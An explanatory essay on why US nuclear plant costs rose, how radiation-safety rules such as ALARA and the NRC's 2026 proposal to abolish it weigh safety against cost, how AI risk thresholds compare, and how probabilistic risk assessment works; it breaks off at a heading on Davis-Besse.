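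In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used the United Engineers estimates to divide the cost of a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. The compilers of the estimates blamed new safety rules, rework, designs that were not ready when construction began, and low morale, but did not say how much each contributed.

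Eash-Gates and colleagues then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure meant to keep radioactive material inside during an accident. They calculated how much of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came from changes in dimensions, prices and the speed of work, and used patents, papers and worker surveys to decide what had caused each change. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspectors and similar staff interrupting work on site, and about 30% to research and development. They attributed most of the rest to declining worker performance, for reasons such as poor morale and missing tools.

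The 30% can't be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. About 80% of the increase also came after 1987, when Westinghouse redesigned the building and made its steel shell five times as thick. The 30% could be too low even for this building, because Westinghouse redesigned it partly for safety and constant rule changes may have contributed to the poor morale.

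### Interest, demand, management and design

Interest rose from about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s, according to the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues. With all other costs unchanged, that increase would raise the total by about 86%. Regulators caused some of the delay that made interest add up, but not the high interest rates.

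Utilities also had their own reasons to build slowly. Benson names lower forecasts of electricity demand and high interest rates among the main reasons why utilities delayed or suspended construction. If a utility slows construction because it no longer needs the power soon, the plant takes longer to build and costs more, so in the data it looks much like one that regulators held up. Licensing itself slowed partly because utilities had ordered so many reactors at once. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* quotes a 1971 report in which the Atomic Energy Commission attributed the slowdown to the orders of 1965 to 1968, new environmental laws and longer hearings.

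Management made a large difference to costs. In 1987, field supervision at the typical nuclear plant cost nearly five times as much as at the cheapest plants, and labour overall cost more than twice as much. Interviews cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials and tools or crews were in each other's way. The Breakthrough Institute, which puts most of the blame on regulation, concedes that the system for setting electricity prices made utilities indifferent to rising costs.

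Recent projects have had similar trouble. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders started from an incomplete design and employed thousands of people who had never worked on a reactor. At times, 40–80% of components failed their tests, according to a Department of Energy report that Pielke cites. Strict federal documentation rules made each failure more expensive to correct, so even here the effects of poor preparation and regulation on cost are hard to separate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors after spending about $9 billion. In *Lessons in Climate Derisking*, Welton and Harrison blame state laws that passed most of the cost to customers, which made it easier to continue with failing projects.

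Productivity fell much faster on nuclear sites than in construction as a whole. Between 1976 and 1987, the rate at which nuclear workers installed steel fell by 40% and the rate for concrete fell by 50%, while productivity across the construction industry fell by about 14%. The sharpest fall on nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, so regulation probably caused at least part of it.

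Another common explanation is that American utilities ordered too many one-off designs. Cohen agrees that almost every plant was custom-made. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most widely built American reactor designs, and that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four. Plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, so this does not show that full standardisation would have failed. An earlier study they cite found that repeating a design reduced costs in the United States and France.

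Local politics probably mattered too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that states with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. We would expect this if local opposition raised the cost of nuclear projects, although the sample is small.

These causes multiply each other, so no study can divide the increase neatly among them. A new rule causes a delay, a badly run site makes the delay longer, and a high interest rate makes each month of it more expensive. Regulation was clearly one of the main causes of the American increase, but Cohen's factor of four is too high an estimate of its separate effect.

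### Other countries

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) calculated how costs changed as seven countries gained experience, and found that rapid falls gave way to rapid rises in the late 1960s and 1970s. Because costs turned upward in several countries at about the same time, an American court ruling or accident could hardly have started all of the increases. Governments may have copied each other's safety requirements, or builders may have run into the same difficulties as reactors got bigger and more complex.

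Lovering and colleagues emphasise that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell at times in some. They conclude that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues answer that, of the seven countries studied, only South Korea had falling costs in the modern era. South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them.

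Koomey and colleagues also dispute the French figures, which came from the national audit office. They say the office left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, and that including these and the full interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. Japan may be a better example of restraint, since Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a study that found stable costs there from 1980 to 2011.

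Even if the better foreign records are accurate, factors other than regulation could explain them. France and South Korea had state-owned utilities that could plan a series of similar plants. The Breakthrough Institute thinks this central control helped limit costs, but notes that costs still rose in Britain and France despite standard designs. The latest French design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. In the United States, Pielke considers rules that changed during construction the best-documented cause of rising costs.

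None of these comparisons measures whether the cheaper plants were as safe as the expensive ones, so South Korea's low costs could mean that American requirements were excessive or that South Korea accepted more risk.

### What the money bought

Some designers and builders of American plants told Cohen privately that the extra requirements had not made the plants any safer, because more pipes and wires meant more things that could break. Cohen finds it hard to tell whether this harm outweighed the benefits. But he argues that the requirements were unjustified, because regulators had been satisfied with the plants they licensed from 1967 to 1973 and later research was mostly reassuring. Emergency cooling systems, for example, turned out to work better than expected.

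In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of electrical cables. An article from the Cato Institute cites the fire as an example of experience that justified new rules. The institute generally favours less regulation, but the article says it is unknown whether the added nuclear rules were worth their cost.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that reactors were already so safe that later rules could have made only a marginal difference. The Three Mile Island accident exposed about 2 million people nearby to an average radiation dose around a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. This is good evidence that the accident did little direct harm to public health, but it doesn't show how likely a worse accident was, and the dose was low partly because the containment building held.

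Benson's study of minor safety incidents comes closest to a direct test. Operating-licence reviews averaged 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for those the utility applied for afterwards. Benson found that an increase of that size correlated with 42% fewer incident reports. Longer construction-permit reviews, more documents from state governments and more amendments to safety reports had no clear relationship with later incidents. Some parts of the process may therefore have been much more useful than others.

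The same data show a much larger improvement after the plants opened. A typical reactor filed 97% fewer incident reports in 2020 than in 1984, and reactors that opened later did no better than those that opened earlier. The additional construction requirements may have achieved little, or their effect may be hidden because regulators also made older plants install some of the new equipment. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the risk of a disaster.

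To judge whether the money was well spent, we would need to know how much the requirements reduced the probability of a severe accident. Suppose they add $1 billion to the cost of a reactor that runs for 40 years, and a severe accident would cost $100 billion. Ignoring interest, the requirements are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly probability of such an accident by at least 1 in 4,000, for example from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. If the probability was only 1 in 20,000 to begin with, even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost.

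None of the cost studies described here makes this calculation. One reason is that the first large probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors appeared in 1975, so there were no comparable estimates when regulators licensed the plants of the late 1960s. Backfits then changed many of those plants, which makes it hard to find a comparison group unaffected by the new rules.

The nuclear record therefore supports the claim that regulation greatly increased costs, but it doesn't show how many of the requirements were wasteful. The best evidence of waste is the rework and idle crews caused by requirements that changed during construction. These added nothing to safety, and utilities could have avoided much of the expense if regulators had settled the requirements before construction began. Regulators could not always do this, because some hazards were discovered only after the plants were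 under construction or in operation.

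## Deciding how safe is safe enough

To call a safety requirement wasteful, we need some idea of how much safety is enough. Under a fixed limit, a firm can stop reducing a risk once it is below a set number. Under an open-ended duty, the firm must keep reducing the risk as long as further reduction is "reasonable". Under a cost test, it must adopt a measure only if the measure prevents enough harm for its price. American radiation protection combines all three, and in 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changing how they work together.

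### The linear no-threshold model

American regulators measure radiation dose in rem, a unit that accounts for how much biological damage each kind of radiation does. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.01 rem. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) puts the typical dose from natural sources, such as radon gas and cosmic rays, at 0.3 to 0.4 rem a year. Beyond this natural dose, the NRC allows nuclear facilities to expose a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year and a worker to 5 rem.

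Some injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose prevents them altogether. Cancer seems to work differently. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC uses a risk of 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. At that rate, the model predicts an average of half a death from a collective dose of 1,000 person-rem, whether 1,000 people receive 1 rem each or 100,000 people receive 0.01 rem each.

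The assumption is very hard to check at the lowest doses. Suppose 10,000 people receive an extra 0.01 rem every year for 70 years. The model predicts 3.5 extra cancer deaths, but about 2,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that total by 40. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose at doses above about 10 rem, and scientists extrapolate from there to lower doses. Cells can repair some radiation damage, so the true risk from small doses may be lower than the model predicts.

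But newer research hasn't found a safe dose. The NRC cites a 2020 review that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two large, continuing studies of radiation workers that have both so far found a linear relationship between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

### One repair job under three rules

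If every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit, and the model gives no reason to stop at any particular dose. ALARA, the duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", grew out of this reasoning. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed a similar duty for American reactors in 1971, and its successor as regulator, the NRC, adopted it in 1975 with the present wording. Under ALARA, a plant that keeps all its workers below 5 rem must still look for reasonable ways to reduce their doses.

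Suppose ten workers will each receive 1 rem while repairing a pump, for a collective dose of 10 person-rem. The plant can reduce the collective dose in three cumulative steps.

| Measure | Extra cost | Person-rem avoided | Cost per person-rem | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead blankets | $10,000 | 5 | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Fixed shield | $40,000 | 3 | $13,300 | $27 million |
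| Robot | $200,000 | 1.5 | $133,000 | $267 million |

The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. It gets this figure by multiplying what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem comes to $10.4 million per death prevented.

Under the fixed limit alone, the plant doesn't have to buy anything, because every worker is already well below 5 rem. Under the cost test, it buys only the blankets. Under ALARA, what it buys depends on how its managers and the inspector interpret "reasonable". A plant willing to pay $20,000 per person-rem would also install the shield, and one that did everything it could afford might buy the robot.

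The result of the cost test depends on the linear model as well as the price. If the true risk from 1 rem were three times the model's estimate, the shield would cost about $9 million per death prevented and pass the test. If 1 rem were harmless, even the blankets would fail it.

### Whether "reasonable" has a stopping point

Devanney, an engineer who advocates nuclear power, argues that ALARA lets a regulator call any requirement reasonably achievable as long as nuclear power remains competitive with other sources after meeting it. When fossil fuel prices rose in the 1970s, he argues, regulators had room to impose more requirements, so the cost of nuclear power rose with the cost of coal. When coal later became cheaper, the requirements stayed. Under such a system, nobody gains much by inventing a cheaper reactor, since new requirements will use up the saving.

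Devanney's most vivid example, which comes from Rockwell, is a spill at a government laboratory in Idaho. A forklift carrying a poorly drained fuel cask dripped slightly radioactive water along a road. The laboratory dug up a strip two feet wide and half a mile long, sent the material away for burial, and had the whole road repaved. The new surface contained local slag that was naturally high in thorium, and it was more radioactive than the material removed. If the story is accurate, the clean-up was worse than doing nothing, but one story can't show how often this happens.

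The text of the duty doesn't support Devanney's reading. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines ALARA as taking economic and social factors into account. As an interim measure, the NRC's 1975 rule on routine releases from reactors required equipment that would reduce the dose to people within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per person-rem. In 2021, when the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, it explained that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and doesn't have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method.

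But practice may differ from the text. By 2026 the NRC had come to believe that people often applied ALARA without a reasonable stopping point, partly because they feared enforcement. It reports that plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and generally spend well above $5,200. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who supports the principle, told Nuclear News that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. So ALARA probably does lead some plants to buy the equivalent of the fixed shield. But high spending does not prove that regulators demanded it. A plant may also spend to save time, since restricted access and more frequent surveys make work in high-radiation areas slow and expensive.

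ALARA probably explains little of the rise in construction costs. It concerns radiation doses, mostly during normal operation, whereas many of the expensive requirements of the 1970s were meant to prevent or contain accidents. The NRC estimates that its whole 2026 proposal would save the industry $9.5 million a year, or only about $100,000 per reactor if all of it went to the country's 90-odd power reactors. Bahadori calls the savings "quite small" and thinks workers could cancel them out by demanding more pay for higher doses. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and the designers of new reactors may gain more than existing plants do.

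### Gross disproportion in British law

British law has a similar duty, to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal set out a test for it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed on him. Mine owners had to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate.

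Under this test, unlike an ordinary cost test, the employer has to prove that a precaution is not worthwhile, and a precaution that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still compulsory. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no fixed ratio of cost to benefit that counts as "gross". Its guidance mentions the ratios used at the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, which were up to 3 for workers and between 2 and 10 for the public, depending on how large the risk was.

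For the pump, a factor of 3 would raise the limit from $5,200 to $15,600 per person-rem, and the plant would then have to install the fixed shield as well as the blankets. The robot costs 26 times its benefit and would fail at any of these factors, so even a test that strongly favours safety can have a stopping point.

One argument for favouring safety is that the firm saves the money while its workers bear the risk, and the firm usually produces the estimates. The argument against is that the extra money might prevent more deaths elsewhere.

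### Cost per life-year

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) showed how much the cost of safety varies. It collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, ranging from medical treatments to pollution controls, and converted each into a cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

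At those medians, the money needed to save one life-year through toxin control would save about 147 through medicine. If a fatal cancer takes 15 years off a worker's life, the NRC's $5,200 per person-rem equals roughly $700,000 per life-year, far more than the medical median even after adjusting for inflation. The fixed shield would cost about $1.8 million per life-year and the robot about $18 million.

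In a follow-up, Tengs and Graham calculated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by moving the money to the most cost-effective measures. Heinzerling, a law professor, and Ackerman, an economist, objected that most of the environmental measures in that calculation had never taken effect, so there was no money to move. Pollution rules also protect wildlife and prevent illnesses that don't kill, which a count of life-years leaves out. Given the enormous spread, regulators still probably weren't applying anything like one price, but the spread doesn't show that society could simply trade one kind of safety for another, since an inspector who lets a plant skip the robot can't send the $200,000 to a hospital.

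### The 1986 safety goals

Instead of pricing each measure, a regulator can decide what total risk is low enough. The NRC did this in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It wanted the neighbours of a nuclear plant to bear no significant additional risk, and gave "significant" a meaning with two numerical criteria:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
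- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allow a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million for accidental death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. In a town of 10,000 people near a reactor, about 20 would die of cancer in a typical year, and the goals would allow the plant to add one death every 50 years. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers have to estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment.

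The goals are not legal limits. They help prevent a ratchet mainly by giving the NRC a reason to reject a proposed requirement when plants already meet the goals. A maximum permitted dose doesn't provide that reason, because it only marks what is unacceptable.

The NRC based the figure of 0.1% on a judgement about what people would regard as negligible, not on costs. A plant might therefore meet the goals narrowly and still have a cheap improvement available, or miss them narrowly and have none worth the money. The criteria also cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few people, if any, so a reactor could meet both criteria and still pose a serious risk of a similar disaster.

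### The proposal to abolish ALARA

In May 2025 an executive order instructed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order's claim that the two "lack sound scientific basis". Before the NRC acted, the Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce economic and operational burdens, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

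The NRC published its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It agreed with the order that ALARA had led to excessive caution, but not that the science required a new model. The NRC found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use and had wide scientific support, and concluded that the evidence did not justify setting a dose below which cancer risk would count as zero. The proposal would remove the term ALARA from the NRC's regulations and keep the annual dose limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public.

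For doses below the limits, a "graded approach" would replace the general duty. A plant would still have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individually monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Under NRC guidance, it could decide on further measures, such as extra shielding, by comparing their cost with the $5,200 figure. The plant in the pump example could therefore buy the blankets and record why the shield was not worth its cost, without doing more. A plant would not need to analyse public doses below 0.025 rem a year and could use the same cost test for higher doses.

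The NRC's main argument is that under ALARA neither plants nor inspectors can tell when a dose is low enough, which leads to inconsistent enforcement. Ho Nieh, its chairman, expects little change at existing reactors but thinks that companies designing new ones could work faster with clear requirements. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) gives an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker who wears full protective equipment to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation.

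Critics doubt that the remaining rules would protect people as well without ALARA. Under the linear model, a worker who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would have an extra 10% risk of dying from cancer. Few workers receive close to that dose, but the NRC itself attributes much of this to practices based on ALARA. Higley notes that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limiting doses to an average of 2 rem a year, and suggests that the United States may need a similar limit if it abandons ALARA. The NRC replies that other requirements and the expense of working in high-radiation areas will keep doses low. That is plausible for existing plants with established practices, but harder to predict for new companies.

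The claim that the limits are unchanged also needs some qualification. A plant could plan for a worker to receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, objects that the NRC would allow this without considering the worker's lifetime dose, and worries that employers might reward workers for accepting more radiation. Facilities could also apply case by case for a higher limit on doses to the public, and the NRC would remove the current 0.5 rem ceiling on such requests.

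The NRC would loosen its standard for radioactive releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. Over 70 years at the limit, that person's estimated risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 3.5 to 8.8 in 10,000. Real neighbours would receive much less. But the Environmental Protection Agency's studies of 412 facilities, which supported the existing standard, found none that exceeded it and few that came close, so keeping it would probably cost existing facilities little.

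Some critics would prefer to repair ALARA. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the principle already permits trade-offs between dose and cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, expected the NRC to define "reasonable" but could be persuaded that the graded approach will work as well. The NRC could have given plants a stopping point without removing the duty by writing the $5,200 test into the definition of ALARA. It rejected a clarification because it doubted that one would change established habits.

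The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reports complaints that this was too short for such a large change, and that the NRC refused to extend it. The NRC must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule. In July, it expected to issue that rule within months. The change was still a proposal in mid-September, according to *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). Nieh said then that the NRC's wider overhaul would continue well into 2027.

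### Thresholds for AI

An AI regulator faces the same choice of stopping rules but has no measure comparable to the rem. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators state directly how much risk would be too much. A risk threshold would specify a kind of harm, its severity, and the largest acceptable increase in its probability. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that causes $10 billion of damage.

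Suppose a developer estimates that its model would add a risk of 1 in 2,000, which meets the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed limit, the developer can stop reducing the risk, although what remains still amounts to $5 million of expected damage a year. Under a cost test, the developer would also have to install a filter that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk, because this prevents $2.5 million of damage. It could refuse a second filter that costs $4 million and halves the risk again, because this prevents only $1.25 million. Under an open-ended duty, it might have to install both.

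This all depends on the estimate of 1 in 2,000, which nobody can yet make with much confidence. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as 1 in 20,000 or as high as 1 in 200, which is five times the permitted level. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which describe things a developer can test, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack without expert help. Radiation regulators similarly limit dose instead of risk, but they have decades of data linking the two. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

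*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further. It proposes that a company first set its risk tolerance, then work out which test results would require stronger safeguards and how well those safeguards must perform. The required protection would increase as the model became more dangerous, much as the NRC's graded measures increase with dose.

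By contrast, a duty to follow the "state of the art", such as the AI Act's requirement for evaluating models with systemic risk, is defined by what the best developers and researchers can do. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or a price. If one well-funded laboratory starts running a new test that takes a month, its competitors may have to run it too, whether or not the test reveals anything useful. The standard can therefore become stricter without a new government rule or any increase in the hazard.

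The duty is written this way for a good reason: AI changes quickly, and a fixed list of tests could become useless within a year. A "state of the art" duty can also allow a test to be removed, since an outdated method is no longer state of the art. But somebody has to decide that the method is outdated, and a developer that drops a test on its own authority will get the blame if the test would have caught a problem.

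## Probabilistic risk assessment

Before dropping a safety requirement, a regulator needs to estimate how much the risk will increase. For rare disasters, waiting to count accidents would take too long. If a reactor has a serious accident once in 20,000 years of operation, the 90-odd American power reactors together would average more than two centuries between accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks the disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, then calculates how often they will coincide.

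American reactor safety originally relied on deterministic rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines these as rules that assess safety without considering how probable an event is. For example, designers might have to show that a plant could survive the sudden break of its largest pipe. Such a rule may be worthwhile, but without a measure of the risk it removes, a regulator can't easily compare it with other rules.

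### One accident, step by step

An assessment starts with a list of initiating events, which disrupt the plant's normal operation, and an estimate of how often each occurs. A real list includes pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes, but suppose this one has only the loss of the plant's outside power supply, which happens once every ten years on average. The reactor still needs electricity to cool its fuel after it shuts down, so it has two diesel generators, either of which is enough.

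An event tree follows the event forward in time and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. If either generator works, the fuel stays cool. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore outside power. Suppose they fail one time in four, in which case the fuel is seriously damaged.

A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes. When the plant needs a generator, there is a 1% chance that it won't start, a 0.8% chance that it will start and then stop, and a 0.2% chance that its fuel is contaminated. Any one of these disables it, so the analyst adds them to get 2%. (The sum is slightly too high because two causes can occur together.) If the two generators have separate fuel tanks and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%.

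The core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability of serious damage to the fuel, is then 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.25 = 0.00001, or 10 per million reactor-years.

Now suppose both generators draw fuel from the same tank. Each one still fails 2% of the time, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But contaminated fuel now stops both at once 0.2% of the time, five times the earlier chance of losing both. Adding the cases in which they fail for separate reasons brings the total to 0.23%, and the core damage frequency rises to 58 per million. Engineers call the loss of both generators to a shared cause a common-cause failure, and it can make a second backup much less useful than it looks.

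The analyst next estimates the consequences. If the containment building fails in one in ten core damage accidents, the plant releases a large amount of radioactive material about 6 times per million reactor-years. The analyst then uses models of wind, population and evacuation to estimate the deaths and contaminated land from each release.

The inputs are uncertain, so the result is too. If the chance of contaminated fuel could be between 0.02% and 2%, the core damage frequency could be between 13 and about 510 per million. When many inputs are uncertain, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary.

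### Which requirement removes more risk

Suppose the regulator of the plant with the shared tank is considering two requirements. One is better maintenance, which would halve the generators' failures to start and to keep running. The other is a separate fuel tank for each generator. The table shows how much each requirement would reduce the core damage frequency, per million reactor-years, as estimated by an analyst who overlooked the shared tank and by one who included it.

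| Requirement | Analyst who overlooked the shared tank | Analyst who included it |
|---|---|---|
| Better maintenance | 7 | 6 |
| Separate fuel tanks | 0 | 48 |

A second tank removes eight times as much risk as maintenance, but the first analyst would recommend maintenance and see no reason to pay for the tank.

Some errors in the inputs wouldn't change this ranking. If the plant loses outside power once in 100 years instead of once in ten, both requirements remove a tenth as much risk, and the tanks still remove eight times as much as the other requirement. The chance of contaminated fuel matters much more. If that chance is 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 500, the two requirements remove about the same amount of risk. An analyst can therefore rank requirements without knowing the plant's total risk, but has to know which inputs the ranking depends on.

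### WASH-1400 and its critics

The first large study of this kind was NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, began it before the NRC existed. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the agency's blog, acknowledges that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC announced in a press release that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident.

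After members of Congress expressed doubts about WASH-1400, the NRC appointed outside experts to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were a sound method and that the NRC should use them more. But it found that WASH-1400 had applied the method with too little data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but was certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The report added that no list of accident sequences can be complete, so analysts have to show that the sequences they omit add little risk. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had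 already shown.

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. Its chairman sent Congress a policy statement in which the agency withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but staff could still use them to compare alternative designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account.

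Ten weeks later, a leaking valve and operator error led to the accident at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the total risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory staff were not giving these problems enough priority. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. One accident could not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, but it supported the study's account of which failures deserved attention.

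People continued to disagree about the total risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. For a core melt frequency of 1 in 20,000, these factors give a best estimate of 1 in 240,000 and a worst case of about 1 in 5,000. In 1982 another report from the same company found that WASH-1400 had underestimated the risk, and an industry body replied that the new figures were 30 times too high.

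In 1990 the NRC published a more thorough study of five plants, NUREG-1150, after a committee of American and foreign experts had reviewed a draft at its request. For a typical pressurised-water reactor, the study estimated the average yearly risk of early death from an accident at 2 in 100 million, one twenty-fifth of the agency's safety goal. The plants already had the equipment that the rules required, and the risk may be low because of it, so the estimate doesn't show that many requirements were unnecessary. To judge a requirement, an analyst has to repeat the calculation without it.

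The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plants' own assessments were too optimistic, partly because they counted only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. It also complained that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. The NRC has since endorsed a professional standard, but the agency's main risk thresholds still apply only to core damage and the releases that follow it.

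### How a plant can drop a requirement

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed. The policy's aims included reducing "unnecessary conservatism" in NRC requirements and supporting new requirements where the analysis justified them. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, explains how a plant can use PRA to request a change to its licence. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the guide's third revision, sorts requests by how much they would increase the core damage frequency.

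| Increase per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The NRC treats all of these numbers as approximate and examines requests more closely as they approach a boundary.

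Suppose the plant in the example already has better maintenance and separate tanks, so its core damage frequency from a loss of power is 3 per million. Going back to ordinary maintenance would raise this to 10. The increase of 7 is in the middle band, so the NRC could consider the request if the plant's total risk was below 100. Going back to a shared tank would add about 49, and the NRC would normally refuse.

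Even if a change would increase risk only slightly, the plant must comply with current regulations or obtain an exemption, keep adequate safety margins, and preserve "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not lead to disaster. It must also monitor what happens after the change, which gives the NRC a chance to notice if the risk estimate was wrong. The NRC considered letting plants drop any requirement beyond "adequate protection" that had little effect on risk or cost more than it was worth. It chose the stricter policy because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing.

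Leak tests of containment buildings are one of the clearest cases of relief. Plants used to pressurise the whole building about three times a decade to measure how much air escaped, which could add days to a shutdown. In 1995 the NRC allowed plants with good results to test once every ten years. It later allowed intervals of 15 years, which spared qualifying plants about three or four tests in that time. The NRC calculated that even one test every 20 years would increase risk imperceptibly, because cheaper tests of individual valves and seals found nearly all the leaks. Experience cannot confirm this calculation, because no American containment has had to withstand a core melt since 1979.

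The NRC has also written guides for using PRA to change how often plants test pumps and valves, how many pipe welds they inspect, and how long they can keep running with equipment out of service. In each case the requirement stays but takes less time, which suggests that partial relief is easier to approve than repeal.

### Davis-Besse

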